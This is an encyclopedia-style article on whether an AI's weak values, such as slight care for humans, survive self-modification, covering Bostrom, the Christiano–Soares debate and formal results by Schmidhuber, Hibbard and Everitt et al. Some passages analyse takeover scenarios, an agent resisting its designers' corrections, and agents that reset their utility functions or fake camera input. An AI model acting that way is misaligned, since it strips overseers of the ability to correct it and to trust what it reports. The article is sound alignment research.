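# Goal preservation and the survival of weak values in self-modifying AI

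## Small values, self-modification and the dispute over them

Goal preservation is the tendency of an agent to keep its present goals while it changes in other ways. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others, such as a person, a company or a chess program. Philosophers and AI researchers study goal preservation because an AI system that can rewrite its own code can also rewrite its goals. Most of their work concerns an agent's main goal, but a narrower question is whether goals that the agent barely cares about also survive. Suppose that an AI cares overwhelmingly about something of no interest to people, and very slightly about people. If keeping people alive requires the AI to give up almost nothing, slight care might be enough to save them, provided that it survives the AI's many rewrites of itself.

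### Values, utility functions and weights

A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something it wants only as a means to something else. A pianist who plays for love of music values the music terminally and the piano tuner's phone number instrumentally. If pianos tuned themselves, the pianist would still value the music but would have no use for the number.

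A utility function assigns each outcome a number, and the agent prefers the outcome or gamble with the higher expected number. For example, an agent might assign 10 to an outdoor concert in good weather, 0 to the same concert in the rain, and 6 to an evening at home. If the chance of rain is 50%, the concert's expected utility is 5, so the agent stays home.

An agent with more than one terminal value can add them up, giving each a weight. The simplest case has two values. The formula is an illustration and comes from none of the works discussed below:

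U = (1−ε)P + εK

Here P measures the AI's main goal, such as the number of paperclips in the universe (the field's standard example of a pointless aim), and K measures how well humans fare. Both run from 0, the worst case, to 1, the best the AI could achieve using all its resources. The weight on K is ε (epsilon). If ε is one millionth, the AI will give up at most about a millionth of P's range to move K from 0 to 1. A weak value, in the strict sense, is a terminal value with a very small weight. The weight has meaning only once the scales of P and K are fixed, which causes a problem discussed later.

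### Self-modification, reflection and Bostrom's argument

Self-modification is any change an agent makes to its own code, its parameters (the numbers a neural network learns in training), its policy for choosing actions, or its goals. An AI modifies itself when it rewrites its planning routine to look further ahead, or when it trains a replacement and hands over its work. The replacement, or any later version, is its successor. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) defines self-modification similarly, as an agent changing the components that govern its own learning and decisions. The paper models the agent as a learner with a range of hypotheses, a rule for updating them, and a further layer that decides which self-edits to accept. An edit that speeds up the planner and incidentally deletes K would take effect only if that layer accepted it.

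Reflection is an agent's examination and revision of its own values by its current standards. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe how people do this in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People introspect, work through tensions between the things they care about, and sometimes try to change feelings that they think are wrong. Someone who eats meat but cannot bear to watch a slaughter may, after thinking it over, give up meat or get rid of the squeamishness. The result depends on what the person already values and how they handle conflicts among those values.

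The usual reason for expecting goals to last comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that an agent is more likely to act for its present final goals in the future if it still has them, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. He called this goal-content integrity. The argument covers only final goals, also called terminal values, because an intelligent agent will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns more.

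That reasoning sets no minimum size for a value. For an ideal agent, which predicts its own future behaviour correctly and uses no resources to think or store information, it applies to even the smallest term in the utility function, though showing this requires a proof. Real systems, however, make mistakes and need resources for memory, and Bostrom himself lists circumstances in which an agent would deliberately change its goals.

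### What "weak" can mean

When people call a value weak, they may mean that it has little weight, that it takes few resources to satisfy, or that it seldom affects a decision. The slight care for humans discussed in this literature is often weak in all three senses, which makes them easy to confuse.

The first question is what share of all resources, s, would satisfy K fully. K is satiable, meaning that once humans have what they need, more resources do nothing for it. Several writers have tried to estimate s for human survival. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guessed in a comment beneath Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Ryan Greenblatt reached a similar figure in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) by estimating delay. Keeping humans physically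 alive would probably set back the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, which would lose the AI well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Keeping them only as digital copies might take a trillionth.

These numbers show how little would be enough, but not why an AI would give it. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), estimated that an AI that captured the Sun's whole output would give up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of it by leaving Earth its sunlight. He compared this with asking Bernard Arnault for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it but has no reason to send it. In the formula, an AI with ε = 0 that spares the sunlight loses a little of P and gains nothing.

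Whether the AI keeps humans alive depends on how the weight ε compares with the share of resources s needed to do so. Assume that P rises in proportion to the resources the AI devotes to it. If the AI devotes everything to P, then U = 1−ε. If it sets aside s for humans, then U = (1−ε)(1−s) + ε. Setting the share aside is better whenever ε is greater than (1−ε)s, or roughly whenever ε is greater than s if both are very small. With a weight of one millionth and a share of one billionth, the AI gains about a thousand times what it gives up, so it keeps humans alive but uses only a billionth of its resources on them. With a weight of one trillionth and the same share, it lets them die.

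An agent's weight on a value can differ even further from the share of resources that the value receives. If K, like P, rises in proportion to spending without limit, the AI spends nothing on humans for any ε below one half, because each unit of resources adds more to its utility when spent on P. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes compared this to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents, and who buys only peaches rather than filling one per cent of the pantry with apples.

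The same commenter objected that even a tiny fraction can be a large amount. If preserving Earth means giving up one galaxy out of a billion, the AI still loses a hundred billion stars. In the formula, an AI that values a living humanity at a tenth of a galaxy has an ε of about 10⁻¹⁰, which is less than the s of 10⁻⁹, so it does not preserve humanity. Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he meant a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of the AI's resources, even after the AI learned how much it had. Another participant found it absurd to expect this of an advanced mind, and thought the expectation reflected a human insensitivity to large numbers that a superintelligence would probably not share. Greenblatt thought it plausible that a superintelligence's preferences would not be fully linear in resources. Neither had much evidence. The point matters a good deal because "a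 millionth part kind" could describe an AI that would give up a millionth of whatever it owns, or one that would give up only a fixed amount, which is far less than a millionth if the AI is very rich.

How often a value affects decisions is separate from how much weight it has. Most people put enormous weight on not killing anyone but never face a choice that depends on it. Conversely, if an AI had to site ten thousand factories and found two equally good locations for each, a tiny concern for humans could decide every choice. Care for human survival might matter only once, when the AI decides what to do with Earth. Frequency becomes important when keeping a value uses resources. In one of Bostrom's exceptions to goal-content integrity, an agent weighs the resources needed to store part of its utility function against the chance that this part will ever make a difference. A value can fail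 that test because it is rarely needed, even if a great deal depends on it the one time it is.

### Christiano and Soares on small kindness

The dispute over slight care for humans took place mostly in blog posts and their comments. Christiano made the hopeful case in a 2023 reply to Soares. By kindness he meant caring about what weak agents want, whichever such agents happen to exist, and he considered only a tiny amount of it, enough to motivate a trivial effort but not a real sacrifice. He argued that humans collectively would give much more than a millionth of their resources to protecting the preferences of weak agents. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he calculated that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and observed that people spend far more than that on preserving the environment or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. On this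 view, an AI a million times less kind than humans might still make a trivial effort on their behalf.

Christiano had two further reasons for expecting some kindness in AI systems. First, evolution and training tend to produce a jumble of preferences, and the more separate preferences there are, the more likely it is that at least a trillionth of the mix is kind. Second, there is almost no selection pressure against such small amounts of kindness. An AI that would devote a billionth of its resources to humans performs almost exactly as well as one that would not, so training and competition have little to select against. He granted that long training on cases where kindness is a serious liability would eventually remove it.

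The point about selection is sound, but it concerns only pressure from outside. An agent that can read and edit its own goals could delete a value that uses almost no resources if it saw any reason to, even without competitors. Selection that is too weak to remove a small value is also too weak to restore it after an accident. The human example has a similar limit. It shows that minds with some kindness can exist and that kindness can withstand a fair amount of thinking, but humans cannot rewrite their own brains.

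Soares argued in a 2022 essay that niceness in an AI would probably not resemble the human kind. The last of his several reasons was that its desirable properties would likely "get shredded under reflection" as the AI sorted out its internal conflicts. In *But why would the AI kill us?* he wrote that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the entire alignment problem. He specified in brackets that he meant care that holds in the limit of capability and under reflection, so trace amounts of care in a young system would not count.

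Soares conceded to Christiano that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of weak agents in precisely the right way, people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. They disagree about how likely an AI is to do this in the right way, which is largely a dispute about what helping humans means, and about what an AI's values would be once it had finished revising them. The exchange persuaded Soares that the argument supported at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans and warp them to its taste instead of killing them. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at around 50 per cent, mainly for reasons that a trace of kindness would not remove, such as war between AIs.

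The most direct dispute over whether kindness survives reflection was between Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Habryka thought it plausible that an AI of roughly human ability would place some value on what existing creatures want. But he expected that concept to break down as the AI grew more powerful and refined its ideas, and suspected that his own kindness might do the same. Christiano doubted that humans, given ample time to reflect, would eliminate 99 per cent of their kindness towards existing beings. Even after such a loss, humans who now give a millionth of their resources would still give a hundred-millionth, which is more than most estimates of what human survival would require. So if kindness starts at the levels Christiano had in mind, pessimists must argue that it would vanish or change its object, because it could shrink a great deal and still be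 enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares mainly argue that an AI that cared a little about humans would probably alter the humans it preserved. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of their supplement, supposes that an AI picks up a preference for free people getting what they want, strong enough that the AI would devote a millionth or a billionth of the universe to it. Their top guess is that the hope of a good outcome for humans would still be an illusion, because the AI's other preferences would distort this one. They compare such an AI to people who love nature but would, if they could, edit out the larvae that eat their hosts alive.

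Outright loss gets less space and more guarded wording. A footnote on the same page reads "we mostly wouldn't expect it to survive" once the AI reflects and modifies itself, but "it" appears to mean the humanlike habit of picking up stray preferences from one's surroundings, rather than a settled concern for people. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* has the clearer statement, that early progress in giving an AI "scraps of vaguely humane goals" might be undone in an afternoon if the AI reflects and finds that on balance it would rather have other goals. This is a claim about what could happen, and it leaves open how often it would happen and why an agent would prefer to be without a small value.

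### Whether a weak value lasts, and whether it arises

Much of this debate is about whether training would give an AI any care for humans to begin with. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that without new techniques a superintelligence would be callously indifferent to whether anyone lives or dies. If Byrnes is right, ε is zero from the start and there is nothing to preserve. The question here is whether an AI that does have a small terminal value would keep it through the changes it makes to itself.

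Whether small values survive self-modification matters most to people who expect alignment to succeed only partly. If these values last, training that gives an AI a faint but genuine concern for people has a permanent effect. Otherwise, the concern has to be strong, or somehow protected, before the AI starts to rewrite itself.

Published estimates tend to combine the two questions. Greenblatt gives perhaps an 85 per cent chance that an AI which has taken over would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, either because it cares about them itself or because it could trade with others who do. He then allows about 20 per cent for the possibility that a small motivation exists but is not enough, which leaves roughly 70 per cent. He applies this discount because the AI might be too impatient to accept a delay, be locked in a race with other AIs, or never get round to such a minor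 priority, but he does not list the possibility that it edits the motivation away.

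## Why an ideal agent keeps even its smallest value

An ideal agent that is about to rewrite itself can compare two equally capable successors. One would maximize the whole function U = (1−ε)P + εK. The other would maximize only P, because the rewrite has deleted K, the care for humans. The agent predicts what each successor would do and scores the results with U, the utility function it has when it chooses.

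The successor that maximizes U cannot score lower than the one that maximizes P. Call their plans A and B, respectively. The U-maximizer could also carry out B, and would if B had the higher expected U, so U(A) is at least as high as U(B). The scores are equal only if B is also one of the best plans for U. If K would improve a decision, as measured by U, then A scores higher and the agent prefers to keep K.

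The argument holds for any ε greater than zero. A smaller ε can shrink the gap between the scores, even to zero, but cannot reverse it. Even a value that only breaks ties is worth keeping. Suppose the AI can build a factory on either of two sites that are equally good for P, but building on one would poison a town's water. The P-maximizer has no reason to prefer either site and might pick the harmful one, while the U-maximizer picks the clean one without losing any P.

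In *AGI-08 Talk*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009) put the argument informally: "the best way to maximize your utility is to maximize your utility". He imagined an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. By its original standards, it would then behave badly for the rest of its existence. Losing a weak value does much less harm, but it too affects everything the agent does afterwards, and an ideal agent takes that loss into account before changing itself.

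The comparison assumes that K takes no resources to keep and that other agents behave the same way whichever function the successor has. Bostrom's exceptions to goal-content integrity are cases where assumptions like these fail.

### What the agent would pay

A model with numbers shows how much a small value is worth to the agent. It is an illustration and comes from no published work. Let x be the share of all resources that the AI spends on humans, and let

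P = 1−x and K = min(x/s, 1).

K rises evenly from 0 to 1 as spending rises from nothing to s, and after that more spending adds nothing. Set s at 10⁻¹², the low end of Christiano's estimate of what human survival would take, and ε at 10⁻⁹. The AI's utility is then

U(x) = (1−ε)(1−x) + ε·min(x/s, 1).

As long as x is below s, each unit of spending on humans subtracts about 1 from U and adds ε/s, which is 1,000. The AI therefore raises x to s. It stops there because further spending would reduce P without raising K.

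| Successor | Share spent on humans | P | K | Score under U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes U | 10⁻¹² | 1 − 10⁻¹² | 1 | about 1 − 10⁻¹² |
| Maximizes P alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 10⁻⁹ |

The difference is 9.99 × 10⁻¹⁰, or almost exactly ε. Suppose the AI can keep K only by giving up a further share c of its resources. Keeping K is still the better choice if c is less than ε/(1−ε) − s, which is again about 9.99 × 10⁻¹⁰. An AI that owned a billion stars would use a thousandth of one star for humans, and would give up almost a whole star more to keep K.

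The ideal agent would not give up two stars to keep K. Suppose an edit saves the AI from losing a hundred-millionth of its resources but unavoidably deletes K. The edit gains about ten times what it loses, so the agent accepts it. If the agent could get a version without the side effect by giving up less than one star, it would choose that version instead. An edit with a 1 per cent chance of deleting K has an expected loss of about 10⁻¹¹, so the agent makes it only if it gains more than that.

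If ε were 10⁻¹¹, the agent would still prefer to keep K, but would give up at most about 9 × 10⁻¹² of its resources to do so. The weight affects how much the agent would give up to keep K, but not whether it prefers to keep it. This limit matters to anyone who hopes that an AI's slight care for people will last, because an AI that rewrites itself many times may come across many edits worth more than a billionth of its resources.

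### Care with a limit and care without one

The result looks very different if K has no point of satisfaction. Let K = x, as in the case of the shopper who buys only peaches. Then

U(x) = (1−ε)(1−x) + εx = (1−ε) − (1−2ε)x.

For any ε below one half, U falls as x rises, so the U-maximizer and the P-maximizer do the same thing and both score 1−ε. The agent therefore has no reason to either delete or keep K.

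For a satiable K, the earlier condition for sparing humans, ε/(1−ε) > s, also determines whether the value matters at all. If ε is too small to meet it, K remains in the function but has no effect, just as in the linear case. The linear case is the satiable case with s = 1, since humans then need everything to be fully satisfied. The condition then gives the same threshold of one half.

In the case between these two, care never runs out but has diminishing returns, as when K is the square root of x. The first small share of resources then does humans so much good that the AI always gives them something, however small ε is. But the best x is only about ε²/4, which for a weight of one billionth is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹. If survival takes a trillionth of all resources, this AI keeps its value, acts on it, and still lets everyone die. The weight can be one billionth in all three cases, and the outcome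 then depends on how much good the first small share does.

A satiable K limits how much humans get, but not how much the AI wants overall. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another page of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI with both satiable and insatiable preferences is insatiable overall. It might satisfy most of its goals with the output of one nuclear power plant, but a single goal that never satiates is enough to make it want the rest of the universe. The formula gives the same result, since the AI in the example spends everything beyond s on P. Humans survive in that example because K is about them and has a large enough weight. The AI's other goals don't help them.

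Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, proved a theorem with a similar structure. They divide the universe into regions and define the agent's utility as the sum of its utilities from each region. The agent can take resources from one region and use them in others. Suppose the state of the region where humans live can change the agent's utility by at most Δu. If resources from that region would raise utility elsewhere by more than Δu, every optimal strategy takes some of them. In the notation used here, Δu corresponds to ε, and the gain elsewhere corresponds to (1−ε)s.

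The Bit Universe is a toy example with linear values. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or burnt. Burning a bit yields one unit of energy, and flipping one takes one unit. The agent values each 1 at its region's weight. If it has a 1 in a low-weight region and a 0 in a high-weight region, it burns the 1 to flip the 0. If a third region, of middling weight, contains another 0, the agent burns that 0 instead and keeps the 1, even though it cares more about the third region than about the low-weight one. A weakly valued thing can therefore survive because the agent can burn something that has no value to it in its current state.

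This luck is limited because caring about a region leads the agent to rearrange it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that the agent burns or sets to 1 essentially every bit in such a region. K in the formula avoids this only because it is defined as how well humans fare.

Competition can also raise s enough that a value stops mattering. The low estimates of s assume that the AI has time to spare. In his comment beneath *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano noted that a delay of a few days makes almost no long-run difference to a whole society of AIs, but that one AI that moves a few days faster than its rivals may take a much larger share of the total. Suppose that keeping Earth habitable lowers an AI's chance of winning such a race by one in a thousand, and that the winner takes everything. The effective s is then 10⁻³, and a weight of 10⁻⁹ is too small by a factor of a million.

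Even so, an ideal agent in a race does not delete K. It gains nothing by deleting K, and if the race ends while some people are still alive, s falls and K affects what the agent does again. The danger is that the agent kills everyone while it still has K, because acting on K would sacrifice too much of its other goals.

### The Gödel machine and Hibbard's proof

Several researchers have proved versions of the argument for precisely defined agents. None of the proofs is specifically about weak values, but each applies to a whole utility function, and so to every term in it. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

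The machine runs one process that acts in the world and, in parallel, another that searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, any available information about its environment, and its utility function, which accounts for the resources computation uses. The search generates candidate rewrites and proofs about them. When it finds a proof that making a rewrite now would yield higher utility than leaving the program unchanged, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace even the proof searcher.

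Schmidhuber proved that such a rewrite is globally optimal if the axioms are consistent, meaning that making it has higher utility than waiting for a better one. An unchanged program keeps searching, so the utility of waiting already accounts for every better rewrite it might find later.

The machine can rewrite its own code, including its utility function. Schmidhuber argued that it could not switch to a bogus function with enormous rewards unless it first proved the switch useful by its present function. A machine with the function U could therefore delete K only after proving that the deletion raises U. In the worked example, no such proof exists unless the deletion brings some other benefit.

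The need for proof also protects K when the machine cannot work out what K is good for. A Gödel machine ignores any rewrite whose usefulness it cannot prove, whether because it lacks the axioms or the time. Schmidhuber treats this as a limitation, because the machine must pass over many real improvements.

Schmidhuber describes two versions of the machine, which handle ties differently. In the main version, the utility of a rewrite must be strictly higher than the utility of leaving the program alone. In the relaxed version, the machine changes itself as soon as it has proved that the change will not make things worse. If K is linear, ε is below one half and keeping K does not lower utility, then deleting K leaves utility unchanged, so the machine can delete K under the relaxed rule but not under the strict one.

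*Model-based Utility Functions* (Bill Hibbard, 2012) uses the strict rule in a shorter proof. The paper is mainly about agents that fool their own sensors to get a high score. Hibbard proposed that an agent should calculate its utility from its learned model of the world instead of from raw observations, so that blinding itself would lower its score. This raised the question of whether such an agent might rewrite its utility function so that it could fool itself.

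Hibbard's agent follows a policy that takes in everything that has happened so far and returns two things, the next action and the policy to use after that action. An agent that never modifies itself always returns its own policy as the second item. The value of a policy is the utility of the present situation plus the discounted value of what follows, and the agent calculates all of it with its present utility function. Hibbard's Proposition 4 states that such an agent can always do best by keeping its own policy, and that it will do so. He makes three assumptions:

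- the agent discounts the future at a constant rate;
- the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program;
- the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

The proof is by contradiction. If a different policy were strictly better than the agent's own at some point, its advantage would have to appear after at least one possible next observation. There, the other policy's choice of action and next policy would have to be better than the agent's. But the agent always makes the best available choice, so no such policy can exist.

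The third assumption follows Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, a journal version of his work on the Gödel machine. Hibbard defends it by asking why an agent would go to the effort of modifying itself for no improvement. That is reasonable, but it means his agent keeps an idle value because of a tie-breaking rule, and an agent with a different rule might not keep it. The proposition also covers only the agent's goals and its discounting. The agent still changes its beliefs, because it learns them from past observations and does not choose them for their future benefits.

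### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) removed the tie-breaking rule and showed which features of an agent the result depends on. At each step, the agent chooses an action in the world and its policy or utility function for the next step, then receives an observation. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, discounted by a constant factor γ per step. The model deliberately makes self-modification easy, letting the agent make any change to its policy or goals at any time. Everitt and colleagues judge the agent's performance by its original utility function, u₁.

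The paper compares three kinds of agent, which differ in which utility function they use to score the future and which policy they expect to be following by then. The last column of the table, which applies the results to a weak value, is not in the paper.

| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects actions from | Attitude to self-modification | What happens to a small K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Either policy | Seeks it | The agent deletes it along with P |
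| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | Indifferent | The agent may lose it by accident, and P too |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it will have then | Avoids harmful changes | The agent keeps it wherever it could improve a decision |

The hedonistic agent scores its future by whatever utility function it will have then. Theorem 14 shows that it does best by adopting a utility function that gives every possible situation a score of 1, which earns it the highest possible total, 1/(1−γ). In the paper's example, a chess program that sends its moves as text finds a bug that lets it also send a command to reset its utility function. It sets the function to always return 1, and from then on has no reason to win at chess. A hedonistic AI with the function U would do the same, whether ε was a billionth or nine tenths.

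The ignorant agent judges plans by its present goals but ignores that a modified self would act differently. Theorem 15 shows that it rates two plans equally if they differ only in how they change the agent. It may therefore adopt a terrible policy, or damage its own circuits, without seeing any harm in it.

The realistic agent, which is the ideal agent of the two-successor comparison, judges by its present goals and correctly predicts what its modified self would do. By Theorem 16, if its first policy is optimal by u₁, every later policy it adopts will choose actions that are just as good by u₁, whatever sequence of observations it receives. If the chess program were realistic, it would leave the bug alone, because a future self that counts any move as good would win fewer games.

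The theorem assumes what the paper calls modification independence. Two histories that differ only in the agent's self-edits must have the same utility and lead to the same observations with the same probabilities. The agent therefore neither likes nor dislikes modification as such, and its code does not directly affect what it observes. Everitt and colleagues could have built in a dislike of self-modification, but that might have ruled out useful changes, such as switching to a faster program that behaves the same way.

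The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent's present policy is optimal by u₁, and the agent is considering a successor that would act badly after one particular observation. Keeping the original policy would do at least as well after every observation, and strictly better after that one. The agent gives every observation some chance of occurring, so the successor has a lower expected u₁, and choosing it would not be optimal. The same reasoning applies to every later step.

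Any strict loss is enough for the theorem to apply, however slightly bad the action is and however unlikely the observation before it. The theorem therefore protects a term with a weight of one billionth as firmly as it protects the main goal.

### From one safe policy to all of them

Hibbard's proposition shows that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues prove the same result differently in their Theorem 20. They take the best policy for an agent that cannot modify itself and add an instruction to keep that policy at every step. The resulting policy is as good as the best self-modifying policy, because a modification can only change which actions the agent takes, and this policy already takes the best ones.

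But one optimal policy that leaves the agent unmodified is weak reassurance, because there may be others that modify it, and the agent might follow one of them. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's statement is true even of ignorant agents. An ignorant agent has an optimal policy that leaves it unmodified, but it rates a policy that modifies it disastrously just as highly.

Theorem 16 closes this gap for realistic agents by covering all optimal policies, however the agent breaks ties. Everitt and colleagues describe these policies as "essentially" non-modifying because the agent may still change itself in ways that don't lower its expected utility under u₁, such as rewriting its code to run faster or reorganizing its memory.

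A realistic agent might also delete K if K would never have improved a decision. The theorem allows this when K is linear and ε is below one half. An ideal agent would delete a value only if it were certain that the value would never be of use, even to break a tie. Suppose it sees even a one-in-a-trillion chance of someday finding two factory sites that are equally good for P but not for people. Deleting K would then carry a small expected loss, so no optimal policy would do it.

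The guarantee applies only to situations that the agent's own choices can lead to. A later policy may be hopeless in circumstances that the agent would never bring about. Everitt and colleagues note that this should not affect what the agent does, but they do not model other people or systems modifying the agent.

The realistic agent preserves u₁ exactly as it stands, including its mistakes. If the designers find that they specified it wrongly and try to correct it, the agent will resist. An AI that refuses to let its care for humans fall below a billionth has a similar reason to refuse to let its makers raise it to a tenth, because by its present standards the new version would devote too many resources to people. An agent whose goals are supposed to change as it learns what people want has a reason to turn itself into one that has stopped learning. An agent can also keep its utility function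 and still tamper with the information that goes into it. The chess program will not rewrite its goal, but the theorem leaves open whether it would rewrite the chessboard program to report wins that never happened. Similarly, if K were defined by what a set of cameras shows, an AI could keep K forever and point the cameras at a film of happy people.

The guarantee applies only to agents that correctly predict the effects of their own modifications. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that it fails for agents with limited rationality. It also applies only to agents that judge the future by their present goals. Everitt and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a system to collect reward, may produce hedonistic agents instead. Their theorems describe what follows if an agent is realistic, but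 they don't show that a rational agent must be realistic, and some philosophers deny that it must.

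## Whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals

A realistic agent keeps K because it scores every future with its current utility function, including futures in which it would have a different one. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. On their view, an AI could stop caring about humans, or about paperclips, without making any mistake in its reasoning.

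The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gathering resources. The paper disputes the thesis's claim about another intermediate goal, goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's final goals unchanged. Rhys Southan, who answered critics of the paper online, accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. The paper denies only that giving the goal up is irrational, and it doesn't predict how often AI systems will do so.

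### The timing problem

The argument uses "instrumental rationality" in a narrow sense. The paper distinguishes means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. Someone who wants to count every blade of grass in a park and buys a notebook to keep the tally is means-rational, whether or not the goal is sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* similarly distinguishes what it would be coherent for a person to intend from what the person has reason to intend.

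Southan and colleagues consider only means-rationality because defenders of the thesis do. These defenders usually also accept Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. An agent that chose its final goals for reasons might easily reason its way to different ones.

The argument has five steps:

1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has.
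2. While an agent still has a goal, it cannot yet have failed to achieve the goal through abandoning it. That failure can come only later.
3. By then the goal is no longer the agent's, so means-rationality does not require the agent to pursue it.
4. An agent that abandons a goal therefore never fails to take a required means to a goal it has.
5. So means-rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals.

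A critic's simplified version of one of the paper's examples illustrates this. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all that day without pressing the button, and on the second day she leaves the wall half finished. According to the paper, she was not irrational on either day, because she worked towards the goal while she had it and stopped only after she had lost it.

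An agent might have other reasons to keep a goal. Someone who believes that killing is wrong has a moral reason to refuse a drug that would make them want to kill, and a person may be worse off for giving up an ideal. But the instrumental convergence thesis is supposed to cover any superintelligence, including one with no moral beliefs and no well-being. Southan therefore argues that the thesis's defenders cannot rely on either reason.

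### What Marian should do on the first day

The same critic replied that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants the wall to be blue and can see that it won't be unless she presses, so she is refusing a necessary means to something she wants. That is irrational whether or not she later fails, just as it is irrational for someone who needs to catch an early train to deliberately set no alarm, even if a barking dog wakes them in time.

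The paper calls this the delay objection. It accepts that an agent is normally irrational if it ensures now that it will lack a means it needs later. It makes an exception when that means is the goal itself, because an agent that has lost the goal will not fail at anything it wants at that later time.

Southan and a critic also disagreed about how to count failures. In the example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it, gives up the goal on Monday night, and declines a slice on Tuesday. The critic counted one failure if she gives up the goal and none if she keeps it. Southan counted none either way, because by Tuesday she no longer has a goal that she fails to meet by declining cake.

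Each count fits a different kind of goal. If Marian wants the wall to be blue, a half-white wall is a bad result by the standard she has on the first day, whatever she wants on the second. If she wants only to avoid failing at whatever goals she has at the time, the half-white wall is no problem. K is the first kind of goal, because an AI does not improve human lives by ceasing to care about them.

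The exception looks weaker if someone else can finish the job. Suppose, in a variation that is not in the paper, that Marian will be away on the second day and has hired a painter. Not telling the painter which colour to use would plainly be means-irrational. Pressing the button has the same effect on the wall, except that the painter is Marian herself. An AI's successor can also be a separate system. An AI that trains a replacement without K is like Marian failing to tell the painter the colour. It has not abandoned a goal of its own, so an exception for an agent's own goals does not obviously cover this case.

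Another critic doubted that Southan and colleagues were describing goals at all. The critic argued that someone who tells their boss they have a goal of finishing a report, but doesn't want to finish it, is closer to lying than to having a goal. Southan replied that this was the issue that needed more work, and agreed that "timing problem" was not the best name for the argument.

### Two ways to score the future

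The critics have the stronger argument about Marian, but means-rationality does not determine what an agent's goals are about or how the agent scores the future. One commenter on the paper wrote the alternatives as formulas. The two-day version here, including its numbers, is an illustration. w₁ and w₂ are what happens on each day, and U₁ and U₂ are the AI's utility functions on those days.

The first agent ranks whole futures by its present values. On day 1 it maximizes

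U₁(w₁) + U₁(w₂).

The second agent has preferences that apply only to the present. It maximizes U₁(w₁) on day 1 and U₂(w₂) on day 2.

Both agents start with ε = 10⁻⁹ and s = 10⁻¹². On day 1, each can make an edit that deletes K and saves 10⁻¹⁰ of its resources. On day 2, each decides what to do with Earth. The first agent rejects the edit because humanity's death on day 2 is a loss under U₁. Even if the agent counts the saving on both days, it would gain 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ and lose almost 10⁻⁹.

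The second agent accepts the edit. It gains 10⁻¹⁰ on day 1 and loses nothing that day, since humans are still alive. On day 2 it has only P and takes the last trillionth of its resources away from humans. Each day it did the best it could by the values it had that day, which Southan and colleagues say an agent can do. Raising ε to nine tenths would not change this outcome, because K has no bearing on the day-1 choice.

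A third possibility, maximizing U₁(w₁) + U₂(w₂), gives the hedonistic agent.

Only the first of these agents protects K. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* notes that the usual argument requires an agent that cares only about maximizing its present function, and the timing problem shows that this is a substantial assumption. The commenter gave three reasons to expect AI systems to satisfy it anyway: humans are roughly like this, nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that are not, and current AIs seem to be a bit like this. Southan found the case plausible but pointed out that it assumes a superintelligence will resemble agents we know, an assumption the original thesis was meant to avoid.

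Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to study agents with randomly selected desires and found that instrumental rationality biases their choices towards preserving those desires. This bias is weaker than a requirement, but it might be enough for someone who hopes that small values last. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence supports a version strong enough to show that AI systems will seek power and disempower humanity.

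*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) identifies a gap that matters more for weak values. Staying in operation can help an agent achieve one of its goals without serving all its goals, weighted and taken together. The same is true of keeping K, which is why the first agent scores the edit with the whole of U.

### Preferences that depend on time or context

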